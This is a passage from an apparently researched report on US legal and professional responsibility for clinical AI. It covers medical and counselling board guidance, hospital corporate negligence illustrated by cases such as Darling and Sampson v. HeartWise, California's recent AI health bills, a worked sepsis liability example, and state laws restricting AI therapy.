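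The other professions agree that responsibility stays with the clinician. Videra Health, a software vendor, summarises the APA's ethical guidance as requiring clinicians to remain "the conscious oversight" for anything AI generates. The National Board for Certified Counselors compared guidance from five counselling organisations, including its own, and found that all of them put professional judgement first and hold the counsellor accountable for outcomes. The American Nurses Association calls nurses the final accountable decision-makers, according to *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026). Guidelines from the APS, Australia's professional society for psychologists, hold psychologists fully responsible for every output of the technology they use. A separate national agency, Ahpra, regulates Australian practitioners.

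The AMA's position is partly about protecting doctors' role. Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* reports that AMA delegates adopted a policy in June 2026 against using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for physicians. A resolution quoted in Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) commits the association to seek laws requiring AI tools to work "at the direction of the treating physician". Doctors have a professional and financial interest in such laws, though the resolution also calls for auditable evidence that tools are safe and effective.

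All of this guidance works best when a clinician sees each recommendation before it is carried out, because a doctor can hardly record a reason for accepting one that the software has already acted on. FSMB wants boards to scrutinise doctors more closely as their tools come nearer to practising medicine, from scheduling software to diagnosis and treatment. Sherman puts AI in a separate category when it orders tests or renews prescriptions without a person reviewing each step, and says that "the existing analysis starts to strain" there.

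### Knowing the tool

FSMB expects doctors to know enough about a tool's design, training data and outputs to judge its reliability and spot bias. It warns against relying on AI so heavily that clinical skills decay. It also warns that doctors who underrate AI may miss a chance to improve care, though this warning is far from a duty to use AI.

Some AI models are too complex for anyone to trace how they reached an answer. FSMB would not ban these "black box" tools, but it asks doctors to give a reasonable interpretation of how the AI arrived at its output and to explain why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. The explanation is much more useful than the interpretation, which may be little more than a guess when the tool is a neural network. To support the explanation, a doctor can check whether the tool performed well in similar patients and whether its answer fits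 the examination and test results.

The counselling boards advise counsellors to evaluate a tool before choosing it, report unexpected results to its developer, and avoid any tool that delivers services outside their own scope of practice. They also advise counsellors to respond in person in a crisis if they have any doubt, because a chatbot with no procedure for bringing in a human may be unsafe.

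The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) covers only consumer products, including those patients use on their own, and excludes clinicians' decision-support and administrative tools. It recommends that clinicians ask patients whether they use chatbots or wellness apps, and then discuss the limits, the privacy risks and any advice the patient has received. The APA accepts such products as an addition to therapy but not as a replacement for it. For example, a socially anxious patient might rehearse introductions with a chatbot, as long as the patient goes on to practise with people. The APA found no large, high-quality trials establishing that these products are safe and effective.

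A therapist who follows this advice may learn that a suicidal patient turns to a chatbot at night, and would then find it hard to defend a safety plan that ignored the chatbot.

### Consent, confidentiality and records

FSMB wants doctors to get consent before they use an AI tool in a patient's care, partly because the tool may take in the patient's data. Doctors should disclose when and how they use AI, what it can and can't do, and how it shares data. They must also be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options themselves, since an AI-generated list of risks is not informed consent. FSMB also asks boards to write disclosure rules that avoid needless paperwork.

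The Joint Commission and CHAI ask for less than the FSMB. Their guidance calls for notifying patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and for obtaining consent "where and when relevant". A hospital could satisfy that wording with a general notice at admission, but a doctor there could still fall short of the FSMB policy.

Counsellors face the most detailed requests. AASCB's guidance calls for consent forms that list the risks and benefits of each AI tool and every third party receiving client information, including outside answering and billing services that use AI. Clients should be able to opt out, even if that means finding another counsellor. That is a realistic option in a city, but if the only counsellor in a county won't work without an AI note-taker, clients there have to accept the tool or go without care. The Australian guidelines from APS are stricter about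 the form of consent and recommend that it be written and specific to each tool.

AI is most likely to cause ordinary disciplinary trouble through record-keeping. Inadequate records were the basis for 6 per cent of disciplinary actions by state medical boards from 2015 to 2019, according to FSMB. AI "scribes" that listen to an appointment and draft the notes could reduce that share by relieving overworked doctors, or increase it if doctors sign drafts they haven't read. FSMB says checking the draft remains the doctor's duty. Some scribes also suggest next steps for the client, and APS warns that clinicians may start to rely on these suggestions. A tool bought for paperwork could then influence treatment, perhaps without anyone having assessed it for that purpose.

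On confidentiality, the Joint Commission and CHAI mostly restate HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. They also recommend contracts that forbid vendors from re-identifying anonymised patients and let the hospital audit how vendors use its data. AASCB advises counsellors to switch off always-listening smart speakers and phones before a session.

### How guidance gains force

Discipline is the most direct way for boards to respond to misuse of AI, because they already have the power to punish substandard care and poor records. They need no AI rule to act against a doctor who copies an AI's mistake into a prescription. AASCB advises counselling boards to handle complaints about AI the same way as any others. The FSMB policy is therefore partly advance notice of how boards may apply their existing rules. The committee responsible for it included representatives of nine medical boards, according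 to JD Supra.

Discipline over AI is harder to trace. Sherman reviewed minutes from 63 medical and osteopathic boards, found that 24 had put AI on the agenda since 2023, and judged that most boards were aware of AI but had gone no further. The examples in the talk include a standing subcommittee in New Mexico and an AI tool that North Dakota's board bought for its own investigations. They include no disciplinary case, though a board may still have brought one. Sherman also asks boards whether their complaint process would flag a complaint as AI-related. An order against a doctor for inaccurate notes might not mention that an AI scribe was involved.

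Guidance has a weaker and less direct effect in court. The American Law Institute's restatement makes practice guidelines more useful to doctors than to patients. The FSMB policy isn't a clinical guideline for any disease, so a judge might not treat it as one. An expert witness could still cite it as evidence of what competent doctors do. If a radiologist dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed and wrote nothing down, the patient's expert could point out that the profession's regulators expect a note. But the missing note would not have caused the injury, so it would mainly make the radiologist's account less believable.

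Psychologists may soon have firmer rules on AI, because the American Psychological Association (APA) is revising its Ethics Code and the draft lists artificial intelligence among the areas of work it covers. Many state boards enforce the code through their own regulations, which gives it a legal force that the APA's advisories lack. The task force was still presenting a draft in August 2026, according to the APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*. Once the APA adopts a final version, each board will have to decide whether to apply it.

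Accreditation matters more to hospitals, because Medicare accepts Joint Commission accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions for payment. So far the commission has not made AI part of accreditation. It launched a voluntary certificate for responsible AI use in June 2026, and Hackensack Meridian Health announced the next month that it had received the first one (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not individual products (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*).

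The certificate's standards are also deliberately loose. Commission officials told Healthcare Dive that they considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI committee, but dropped the idea because in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also handle maintenance. National Law Review's *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Release First-of-Its-Kind Guidance* (2025) expects the guidance to inform future accreditation standards. If it does, hospitals will have a strong financial reason to comply. Malpractice insurers could put similar pressure on small practices by making compliance a condition of cover.

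Legislatures can also turn guidance into law. According to the Medical Board of California, the state's bill AB 1979, as amended in April 2026, would have required health facilities and doctors' offices to ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the output of decision-support software. Illinois law already requires therapists to get consent before using AI on recorded or transcribed sessions.

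### Clinicians who did not choose the tool

The FSMB policy fits a doctor who picks an AI tool, studies it and decides when to use it. Many doctors have no such choice because their employer builds the AI into the record system. *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024) reports that the policy still holds doctors responsible when a hospital supplies the AI. One objection is that these doctors may be unable to inspect a tool they did not choose. HealthITAnalytics' *Federation of State Medical Boards publishes AI governance best practices* reports that the AMA had a different concern at the time, which was that holding physicians liable for AI tools would endanger the tools' adoption.

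The FSMB expects the record to show how the doctor used each result a tool produces, which is a practical burden as well as a legal one. An emergency doctor who receives 60 alerts in a shift and spends 30 seconds documenting each response loses half an hour with patients. Doctors under that pressure may paste in the same sentence every time, which would formally comply with the policy but give a later investigator no useful information.

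FSMB holds doctors accountable for their use of AI but expects hospitals, insurers and developers to share the work. Its policy recommends that hospitals and insurers that select AI tools teach doctors about them, give them access to performance reports and regularly review how well the tools work. It also wants developers to build tools that medical boards can audit. The Joint Commission and CHAI give hospitals more detailed guidance, advising them to ask vendors how they tested a tool and for which populations, train staff for their particular roles, and check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than administrative ones. A doctor could reasonably meet FSMB's expectations at a hospital that did all this. If the hospital ignored the guidance, which is voluntary, the doctor would still be accountable to the medical board.

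The objection is strongest for faults that no clinician could detect. A doctor can notice that a recommended dose is wrong for a patient with failing kidneys, but not that a software update has made the tool slightly worse for older patients, which shows up only in data from thousands of cases. Boards could take this into account without new rules, because the standard of care already allows for the circumstances, which would include what the hospital disclosed. The FSMB policy would be fairer if it explicitly distinguished faults a clinician could detect from those no clinician could.

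The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) has begun to look beyond the individual doctor. In May 2026 it approved a report on outside influence over clinical judgement, including pressure from corporate owners and restrictive employment terms, according to Hooper Lundy's *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence*. Later that month, FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) described a group that plans to develop recommendations or model guidelines on AI, including tools that health systems embed in their workflows and tools that act with little or no supervision by a doctor. It is due to report in April 2027. Most boards will need new legislation to enforce any recommendations for hospitals and developers, because their authority covers only the people they license.

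## What does a hospital or clinic owe patients when it deploys AI?

A medical board cannot discipline a hospital for a faulty AI tool, but an injured patient can sue the hospital. If no clinician was careless, the patient cannot rely on vicarious liability and needs a claim against the hospital itself. Most states allow such a claim under the doctrine of corporate negligence.

### Where corporate negligence comes from

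The leading case is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, which the Supreme Court of Illinois decided in 1965. Dorrence Darling, aged 18, broke his leg playing college football, and the doctor on emergency call set it in a cast. The next day his toes were dark and cold. The cast was so tight that much of the tissue in the leg died, and surgeons eventually amputated below the knee. The doctor settled, but Darling took the hospital to trial, and the jury awarded him $150,000.

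The hospital argued that it only provided the setting and that the doctor was responsible for treatment. The court disagreed, because modern hospitals "do far more than furnish facilities for treatment". The jury could reasonably find that skilled nurses would have recognised the danger and, if the doctor did nothing, reported it to the hospital's management. It could also find the hospital negligent for not reviewing the doctor's work or requiring a second opinion. The court allowed state regulations, accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of what the hospital should have done, though none was conclusive.

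By 2005 more than 340 state and federal cases had cited *Darling*, according to Wiet, a former general counsel of Northwestern Memorial Hospital. Pennsylvania's supreme court set out the duties most fully in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991). A hospital must keep its facilities and equipment safe, choose competent doctors, oversee everyone who treats patients there, and adopt and enforce adequate rules on the quality of care. A patient who sues must also show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the problem that caused the harm.

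Not every state accepts the doctrine of corporate negligence. In *McCord v. Laurens County Health Care System* (2020), patients sued a South Carolina hospital because it had let a doctor practise there without insurance that covered their claims. The state's court of appeals declined to recognise the doctrine "at this time", as the law firm Spartan Law explains. Courts have also been slower to apply it to clinics, so there is less precedent for holding a clinic to the full list of hospital duties. A clinic is still liable for its employees, and a patient can still argue that the clinic was negligent in the ordinary sense.

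### What the duty requires for an AI tool

No reported decision appears to apply corporate negligence to a clinical AI system. But the existing duties can be applied to one fairly easily, because an AI tool is equipment and a hospital needs rules for using it.

A hospital's duty to its patients starts when it chooses a tool. It should check whether a prediction model suits the patients on the ward, as it would before buying an infusion pump. If a developer trained and tested a model on adults, a children's hospital that buys it based on those results has chosen poorly, even if the model works well for adults.

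The hospital should then test the tool on its own patients. A 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* shows why. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked a sepsis model built by Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. The model caught only a third of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospital stays.

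In that study, about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. Over those 1,000 stays, the model would have raised about 180 alerts. It would have caught 22 of the patients with sepsis and missed the other 44. A hospital that relied on the developer's more favourable figures would not have known this. Epic has since changed its model, but the study makes it harder for any hospital to argue that local testing is an unusual precaution.

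Staff training has to cover what the absence of an alert means, as well as how to respond to alerts. In the same data, 44 patients had sepsis among the 820 stays without an alert (5.4 per cent), compared with 6.6 per cent of all patients. Patients without an alert were therefore only slightly less likely to have sepsis than patients overall, and a nurse who took the absence of an alert as an all-clear would have been badly misled.

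Monitoring an AI tool after deployment is the duty that most clearly belongs to the institution. A tool that passes its first test can still get worse through drift, which happens when changes in patients, laboratory equipment or record-keeping make new data unlike the data the model learned from. If a tool's detection rate falls from 80 to 65 per cent over two years, it misses 15 more patients in every 100 with the disease. A nurse who sees a few such patients a month is unlikely to notice, but a hospital that compares alerts with final diagnoses every quarter would.

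Finally, the hospital has to act on warnings. Once nurses have reported that a tool misses obvious cases, or the vendor has issued a notice about a fault, the hospital has the knowledge that *Thompson* requires. It can switch the tool off, change the alert threshold or tell staff not to rely on it. The hospital is also responsible for what reasonable checks would have revealed, even if it never measured the tool's performance and so has fewer damaging records.

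How much checking is reasonable will depend partly on what other hospitals do. In *Barkes v. River Park Hospital, Inc.* (2010), the Tennessee Supreme Court judged a hospital by the care that hospitals in the community generally use. It reinstated a jury's verdict against the hospital, which had failed to enforce its own patient-care policies. A hospital that adopts an ambitious AI policy and ignores it may therefore be worse off in court than one that follows a modest policy. Under *Darling*, accreditation standards can also be evidence of what a hospital owes, so a patient's lawyer will probably offer the voluntary AI guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI too. The hospital will reply that the guidance is not yet an accreditation standard.

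Patients must still prove causation. A patient who shows that the hospital never tested a tool must also show that a test would have exposed the fault, that a reasonable hospital would then have acted on it, and that this would probably have prevented the injury.

### What happened in earlier software cases

AI had seldom appeared in court decisions, so Mello and Guha reviewed lawsuits over both AI and conventional software, inside and outside health care, according to Stanford Medicine's blog Scope. The health-care cases about physical injury fell into three groups. In the first, patients blamed defects in software that hospitals use to manage care, such as a confusing screen for ordering drugs. They typically sued the developer over the product and sometimes sued the hospital over how it chose or maintained the system. In the second, patients sued clinicians who had consulted software before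 making a decision, and courts mostly treated these as ordinary malpractice claims about whether the clinician should have followed the software's advice. The third group involved software inside devices such as implants and surgical robots, and these patients often struggled to identify the fault.

Stanford HAI used these cases to develop a way for hospitals to rank their AI tools by legal risk. The ranking is based on how likely the tool is to make errors, how likely someone is to catch an error in time, how serious the injury would be, and how likely a court is to award compensation. A tool that drafts appointment letters poses little risk on nearly all of these measures, while one that decides which emergency patients can wait ranks high because an error can kill and there may be no time to catch it.

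Most malpractice claims settle, often confidentially, so the published decisions in this sample are not typical of all disputes. Mello and Guha nevertheless warn that exaggerated fear of liability can harm patients by making hospitals too cautious. Older decision-support software prevented injuries and malpractice claims, and they think courts could eventually regard failure to adopt newer tools as harmful.

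### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

The Alabama case *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* shows how a contract can determine what each firm owes a patient. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for a heart check in August 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic licensed its screening programme from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the data to HeartWise, where software labelled each result normal or abnormal and no doctor reviewed the report.

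Sampson's report described his heart ultrasound as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner at the clinic in effect told him he was healthy. Seventeen days later he collapsed and died of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, another congenital heart condition. His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors.

In 2023 the Supreme Court of Alabama rejected a widow's negligence claim against HeartWise. She had accused HeartWise of misreading scans and failing to refer her husband to a cardiologist, but the court held that those jobs belonged to the doctors. The software licence left "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care" to the clinic. HeartWise's tasks were to supply the software, enter the data correctly and send back the report.

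*AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, cites the case as evidence that contracts can protect developers. The case does show this, but the protection is limited. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for the accuracy of its software's protocols. The widow lost on those points because she neither alleged an error in either nor offered evidence of one. She also hadn't pleaded that HeartWise designed the programme badly. A patient with an expert who can show that a model's outputs were wrong would have a much stronger claim.

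HeartWise also faced a fraud claim over its advertising. Its brochure said that the assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", while its lawyers argued that the programme screened patients and did not diagnose them. The court revived the claim because a jury could find that Sampson had relied on the company's statements. One judge dissented on this point, noting that Sampson had written on the clinic's form that he heard about it from his sister.

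The most important testimony for clinics came from the widow's own cardiology expert. He criticised the clinic, rather than HeartWise, for using the programme on a 29-year-old when it was built for people in their fifties, whose likely heart problems are different. HeartWise's software was simpler than today's AI, but a clinic can make the same mistake with any model. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, but only because these defendants had never asked the trial court to dismiss them.

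### Moving the cost by contract

A hospital and a vendor can agree on who pays for an injury, but their agreement does not bind the patient, who never signed it. Vendors usually want the contract to include a disclaimer, a liability cap and an indemnity. The disclaimer states that the software comes without a promise of accuracy and that clinicians make all decisions. The cap limits what the vendor owes the hospital, often to a year's fees. The indemnity may require the hospital to cover the vendor's losses from patients' claims.

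Suppose a hospital pays $150,000 a year for an AI tool and loses a $2 million lawsuit because of a defect in it. If the vendor agreed to indemnify it in full, the hospital can recover the $2 million. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, it recovers $150,000. If the hospital agreed to indemnify the vendor, it may have to pay the vendor's share as well. The hospital has the best chance of changing these terms before it signs, particularly when several vendors want its business.

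A vendor's indemnity protects a hospital only if the vendor has the money or insurance to pay. A start-up may have little money, and the professional liability policies that technology companies buy commonly exclude bodily injury. A hospital therefore needs to ask what insurance the vendor carries and whether it covers harm to patients.

Malpractice policies generally insure clinicians and hospitals against claims arising from professional services. A doctor who relies on a mistaken AI reading is still providing a professional service, so an ordinary policy should cover the claim unless it has an AI exclusion. Coverage is less certain when software acts without a clinician, because the insurer may argue that no insured professional provided the service. Other lines of insurance have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced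 optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional errors. Neither is a standard malpractice exclusion, but a hospital that relies on several policies could have a gap in its coverage.

### The federal duty on discriminatory tools

Contracts cannot remove a hospital's duties under civil-rights law. A 2024 federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits health-care organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI and simple scoring charts. Since May 2025, these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, such as a kidney-function formula that adjusts for race. They must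 also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the organisation's size and on what the developer disclosed.

The duty was still in force at the end of 2025, though weaker than when it was adopted. That October, a federal judge in Mississippi struck down the wider 2024 rule's protections for gender identity but left its requirements on race, age and disability. In April, President Trump had told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that disadvantage one group. Biased AI usually causes this kind of discrimination, so federal enforcement looks unlikely for now. The health department could also repeal the regulation by issuing a new one, so hospitals should check the current text before relying on it.

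### California's new laws

California has gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026, a state law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A hospital that used AI is not automatically liable under the law, because it can still dispute causation or argue that someone else, including a clinician, was at fault.

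On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further bills, which take effect in January 2027. Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes both. AB 1979 requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when decision-support software informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing functions that state law reserves to licence holders. Taking "reasonable steps" is a weaker requirement than the April version's outright ban on decisions based solely on the software. But a hospital that gives nurses three minutes per patient and penalises them for disagreeing with the software would have trouble meeting even that.

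AB 1979 also brings health-care chatbots under California's medical confidentiality law. A patient who tells a hospital's chatbot about a sexually transmitted infection should get the same protection as one who tells a nurse. California law already lets patients claim $1,000 each for a negligent release of their medical information without proving damage. If courts apply that remedy to chatbots, a leak of 10,000 patients' conversations could cost $10 million.

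SB 503 requires developers and deployers to identify, document and mitigate specified risks that an AI system will affect some groups unfairly, and requires deployers to keep monitoring for them. This turns part of what a hospital might owe under corporate negligence into a statutory duty. ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, asked Newsom to veto the bill. Its members include hospital systems, technology companies and digital health providers that sell directly to patients, all of which may have to comply.

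A patient could try to use a breach of either statute to support a negligence claim, because California courts can presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. The defendants would probably reply that the legislature intended only regulators to enforce these statutes.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

AB 316 leaves a hospital or vendor free to blame the clinician who accepted the AI's mistake. Assemblymember Liz Ortega's AB 2575 would have restricted that argument. The June 2026 version, which CalMatters reproduces in its digest, would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a decision-support system from claiming that a health worker's failure to override it was a "superseding cause" of the harm.

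A superseding cause is a later event that cuts off the liability of whoever was careless earlier. If a hospital installs a defective dosing tool and a nurse gives the dose it recommends, the hospital and vendor might argue that the nurse's failure to spot the error relieves them of liability. Courts usually reject this argument when the later carelessness was foreseeable, and a busy nurse is highly likely to follow a tool her employer gave her. The bill would therefore have changed fewer verdicts than its supporters implied. It would have helped patients mainly by removing an argument that can prolong a case and lower a settlement. As worded, it would not have stopped a defendant from asking the jury to assign part of the fault to the nurse.

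The bill would also have required facilities to give clinicians information about each tool, including a notice of their right to override it. According to California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis for legislators, the right would have applied when a worker acting within their scope of practice judged an override appropriate for the patient, or needed one to meet the standard of care or comply with the law. The bill would have banned retaliation against workers who used that right.

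The California Nurses Association, which co-sponsored the bill, argued in *Safeguards for A.I. in Health Care* (2026) that hospitals expect clinicians to follow opaque, error-prone systems that they cannot independently evaluate or easily override. It added that this exposes clinicians to liability for decisions the technology imposed on them. When the legislature passed the bill, the California Nurses Association (2026) said the measure would stop companies from using a health worker as a "scapegoat".

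Hospitals, health plans and doctors' groups opposed AB 2575. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition letter to the state senate, objected that workers could override potentially life-saving information without review. The coalition warned that if a nurse wrongly dismissed a sepsis alert and the hospital required retraining, the nurse could accuse the hospital of retaliation. It also said that the disclosure forms assumed every tool was a modern AI model, and that the costs would fall hardest on hospitals serving poor patients. Ortega told Capitol Weekly that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care.

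The hospitals were right that the bill posed a problem for discipline. It protected an override that a worker judged appropriate, yet a hospital must be able to correct a worker whose judgement was poor. But the letter's specific complaint about liability concerned discipline after an override. It did not explain why a vendor should escape liability when a nurse fails to notice the vendor's error.

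Newsom also did not mention the superseding-cause provision in his veto message. According to Bihorac, he objected that the ban on retaliation would make the Labor Commissioner, who handles workplace complaints, decide questions of clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. That objection gives no reason to reject the superseding-cause provision, because judges and juries would have applied it, and they decide clinical questions in every malpractice trial.

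The same day, Newsom also vetoed SB 903, a bill on AI in therapy. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions still won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for. Labour leaders had tied their support for his expected presidential campaign to those bills. In a statement carried by Targeted News Service, National Nurses United called the veto of AB 2575 a "green light" for hospitals to discipline nurses who override unsafe AI. That overstates the effect, because California already bans retaliation against health workers who complain about the quality of care, though a nurse who overrides a tool without complaining is less clearly protected.

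### A missed case of sepsis

A teaching case in Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* helps show how these rules fit together. A hospital uses a tool called VitalSign that scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when it predicts a sepsis risk of at least 25 per cent. Before that, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift, using observation and a simpler risk calculator. The patient is Mr Park and his nurse is Ms Dee.

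Suppose Park is in a California hospital with pneumonia. At 2 a.m. Dee notices that he is confused and breathing fast, but VitalSign puts his risk at 18 per cent and raises no alert, so she waits. At 8 a.m. a doctor finds him in septic shock. He survives with permanent kidney failure. The hospital had dropped its old screening when it bought VitalSign and had never tested the tool on its own patients. The vendor had learned from other customers that its latest update scored pneumonia patients too low, but had told nobody.

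Whether Dee was negligent depends on what a competent nurse would have done. If a competent nurse would have called a doctor about a confused patient who was breathing fast, the low score does not excuse Dee for failing to call, just as an AI recommendation does not excuse the oncologist who gives an unusual dose. She has a stronger defense if the hospital taught nurses that no alert meant no sepsis.

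The hospital is vicariously liable for Dee and may be negligent itself. The strongest point against the hospital is that it dropped the old screening without testing the replacement. The alert threshold is a weaker point. An alert at 15 per cent would have flagged Park, but it would also have produced more false alarms, and his lawyers would have to show that 25 per cent was unreasonable given what was known at the time.

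The vendor will rely on a clause giving clinicians the final decision, as HeartWise did. But unlike Sampson's widow, Park has evidence that the software itself was inaccurate. He also has evidence that the vendor concealed the inaccuracy. He may still have to persuade the court to treat software as a product.

All three can also dispute causation. If 70 per cent of similar patients suffer kidney failure when treatment starts at 8 a.m. and 30 per cent when it starts at 2 a.m., earlier treatment would have prevented 40 of every 70 cases, or 57 per cent, which is just enough for Park to win.

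Suppose the jury assigns 20 per cent of the fault to Dee, 45 per cent to the hospital and 35 per cent to the vendor. It awards $1.2 million for lost earnings and medical care and $400,000 for pain and suffering. In California the plaintiff can collect all of the financial loss from any one defendant, but each defendant owes only its own share of the award for pain and suffering. The hospital pays Dee's share because it employs her.

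| Situation | Hospital pays | Vendor pays | Park receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | $1.04 million | $560,000 | $1.6 million |
| Vendor is bankrupt and uninsured | $1.46 million | Nothing | $1.46 million |
| Hospital agreed to indemnify the vendor | $1.6 million | Nothing | $1.6 million |
| Court treats Dee's inaction as a superseding cause | $1.6 million | Nothing | $1.6 million |

If VitalSign had raised an alert and Dee had dismissed it, her share of the blame would rise and the vendor's would fall, perhaps to nothing. The hospital's share would depend on how many false alarms it had allowed the tool to produce. If Dee had already answered 40 alerts that night and 38 were false, a jury might well blame the hospital more than her.

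The superseding-cause defence would save the vendor $560,000 but would not help the hospital, which employs Dee and pays for her mistakes anyway. If the clinician who trusted the low score were instead an independent doctor, the hospital would not normally be vicariously liable, so both it and the vendor could escape liability if the defence succeeded. Park would then have to collect the whole $1.6 million from the doctor, whose insurance might cover only $1 million.

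## Which US states ban AI therapy, and what exactly do the laws forbid?

Courts divide the blame after an AI tool harms a hospital patient, but several states have restricted AI therapy in advance. Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont forbid companies from offering therapy through AI unless a professional provides it, and Nevada bans AI systems built to provide mental health care. Colorado limits what therapists may delegate to AI and what companies may claim about it. Tennessee restricts only the claims, and Utah permits mental-health chatbots under certain conditions. None of these laws penalises a person for confiding in a chatbot.

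### Reserving therapy for professionals

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, was the first law to take the strictest approach. It bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, expressly including therapy through online AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Those professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or talk with clients in any form of "therapeutic communication". AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it.

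Illinois law defines therapeutic communication as any spoken, written or non-verbal interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is intended to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural health concerns. This includes offering empathy to a client in distress. A therapist's scheduling program may therefore remind a client of her appointment, but it must not comfort her if she replies that she can't face leaving the house.

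Illinois therapists can still use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, as long as they take full responsibility for everything it produces. Before AI uses a recording or transcript of a session, the client must get written notice and give specific consent. Accepting an app's general terms of use does not count as consent.

Parts of the Illinois act are oddly drafted. The ban on detecting emotions would stop a psychologist from using software that scores a client's voice for signs of depression, even if only the psychologist saw the score. The act also leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional. Read literally, that would forbid psychiatrists to offer psychotherapy at all, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended. It more likely meant to exempt them from the limits on AI, which would let psychiatrists use chatbots that psychologists could not.

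The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) borrows much of the Illinois wording. Unlike the Illinois law, its amended text lets AI hold therapeutic conversations with a client who has consented and has an established relationship with the professional. The professional remains responsible for clinical judgement and "reasonable therapeutic oversight", but not for the vendor's design, algorithms or outputs.

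Suppose a therapist recommends a chatbot to a client, and it tells the client to stop taking an antidepressant. In Illinois, the therapist would already have broken the law by letting the chatbot hold that conversation. In Rhode Island, the outcome would depend on whether the therapist's oversight was reasonable, for example whether the therapist had ignored an earlier transcript in which the chatbot gave similar advice. If a client chooses an AI product independently, a Rhode Island therapist must monitor the client's safety and discuss the software's risks, which makes part of the American Psychological Association's existing advice legally binding there.

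The Vermont General Assembly's *No. 156* (2026) bans only corporations and other entities from offering AI therapy. Its definition of "mental health professionals" includes peer support providers and psychotherapists without a licence, so it depends more on professional status than on licensing. These professionals may use AI tools that comply with HIPAA if they review and approve "any mental health services". The act leaves open whether they must approve each message before a client sees it or may approve a whole programme in advance.

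Maine's law is closer to the Illinois model. It bars AI from therapeutic communication with clients and requires approval of AI-drafted plans, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Maine*. It exempts AI interventions that federal health agencies authorise or that researchers use solely within an approved project. Clients cannot lose their therapy for refusing to let AI help with their records, according to BillTrack50's *ME LD2082* (2026).

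### Restricting claims and programming

Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) mainly regulates the AI product. It forbids an AI provider to state or imply that its system can deliver professional mental health care. The provider also may not describe the system, or an avatar within it, as a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor.

A company could comply with those limits alone by rewriting its advertisements and keeping its product. Nevada therefore also bans any system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. An app built to treat depression falls under the ban whatever its maker calls it. A general chatbot probably doesn't, because its developer trained it for many uses, from recipes to tax questions. The ban is harder to apply to a general model that a company has adjusted with thousands of therapy transcripts,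 because the statute doesn't define how much adjustment makes a system "specifically programmed".

Nevada also restricts clinicians more than Illinois does. They may not use AI in connection with providing care directly to a patient, and may use it only for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and organising session notes. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental-health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers, though these staff may use it under a policy from the state's education department.

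According to LexBlog (2026), Tennessee's law forbids anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing to the public that the system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. A company could comply with this law and still offer a chatbot that leads users through a full course of therapy, although Tennessee's older licensing laws might still apply.

Utah's HB 452 allows mental-health chatbots but regulates them. According to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a chatbot must disclose that it is AI before use, after a user has been away for seven days, and whenever a user asks. Companies may not sell or share users' health information or input, or use that input to target advertisements. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains an affirmative defence, which the company must prove. Utah has separately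 experimented with exempting some AI services from its rules.

| State | In force | Main prohibitions | Permitted AI uses | Exemptions |
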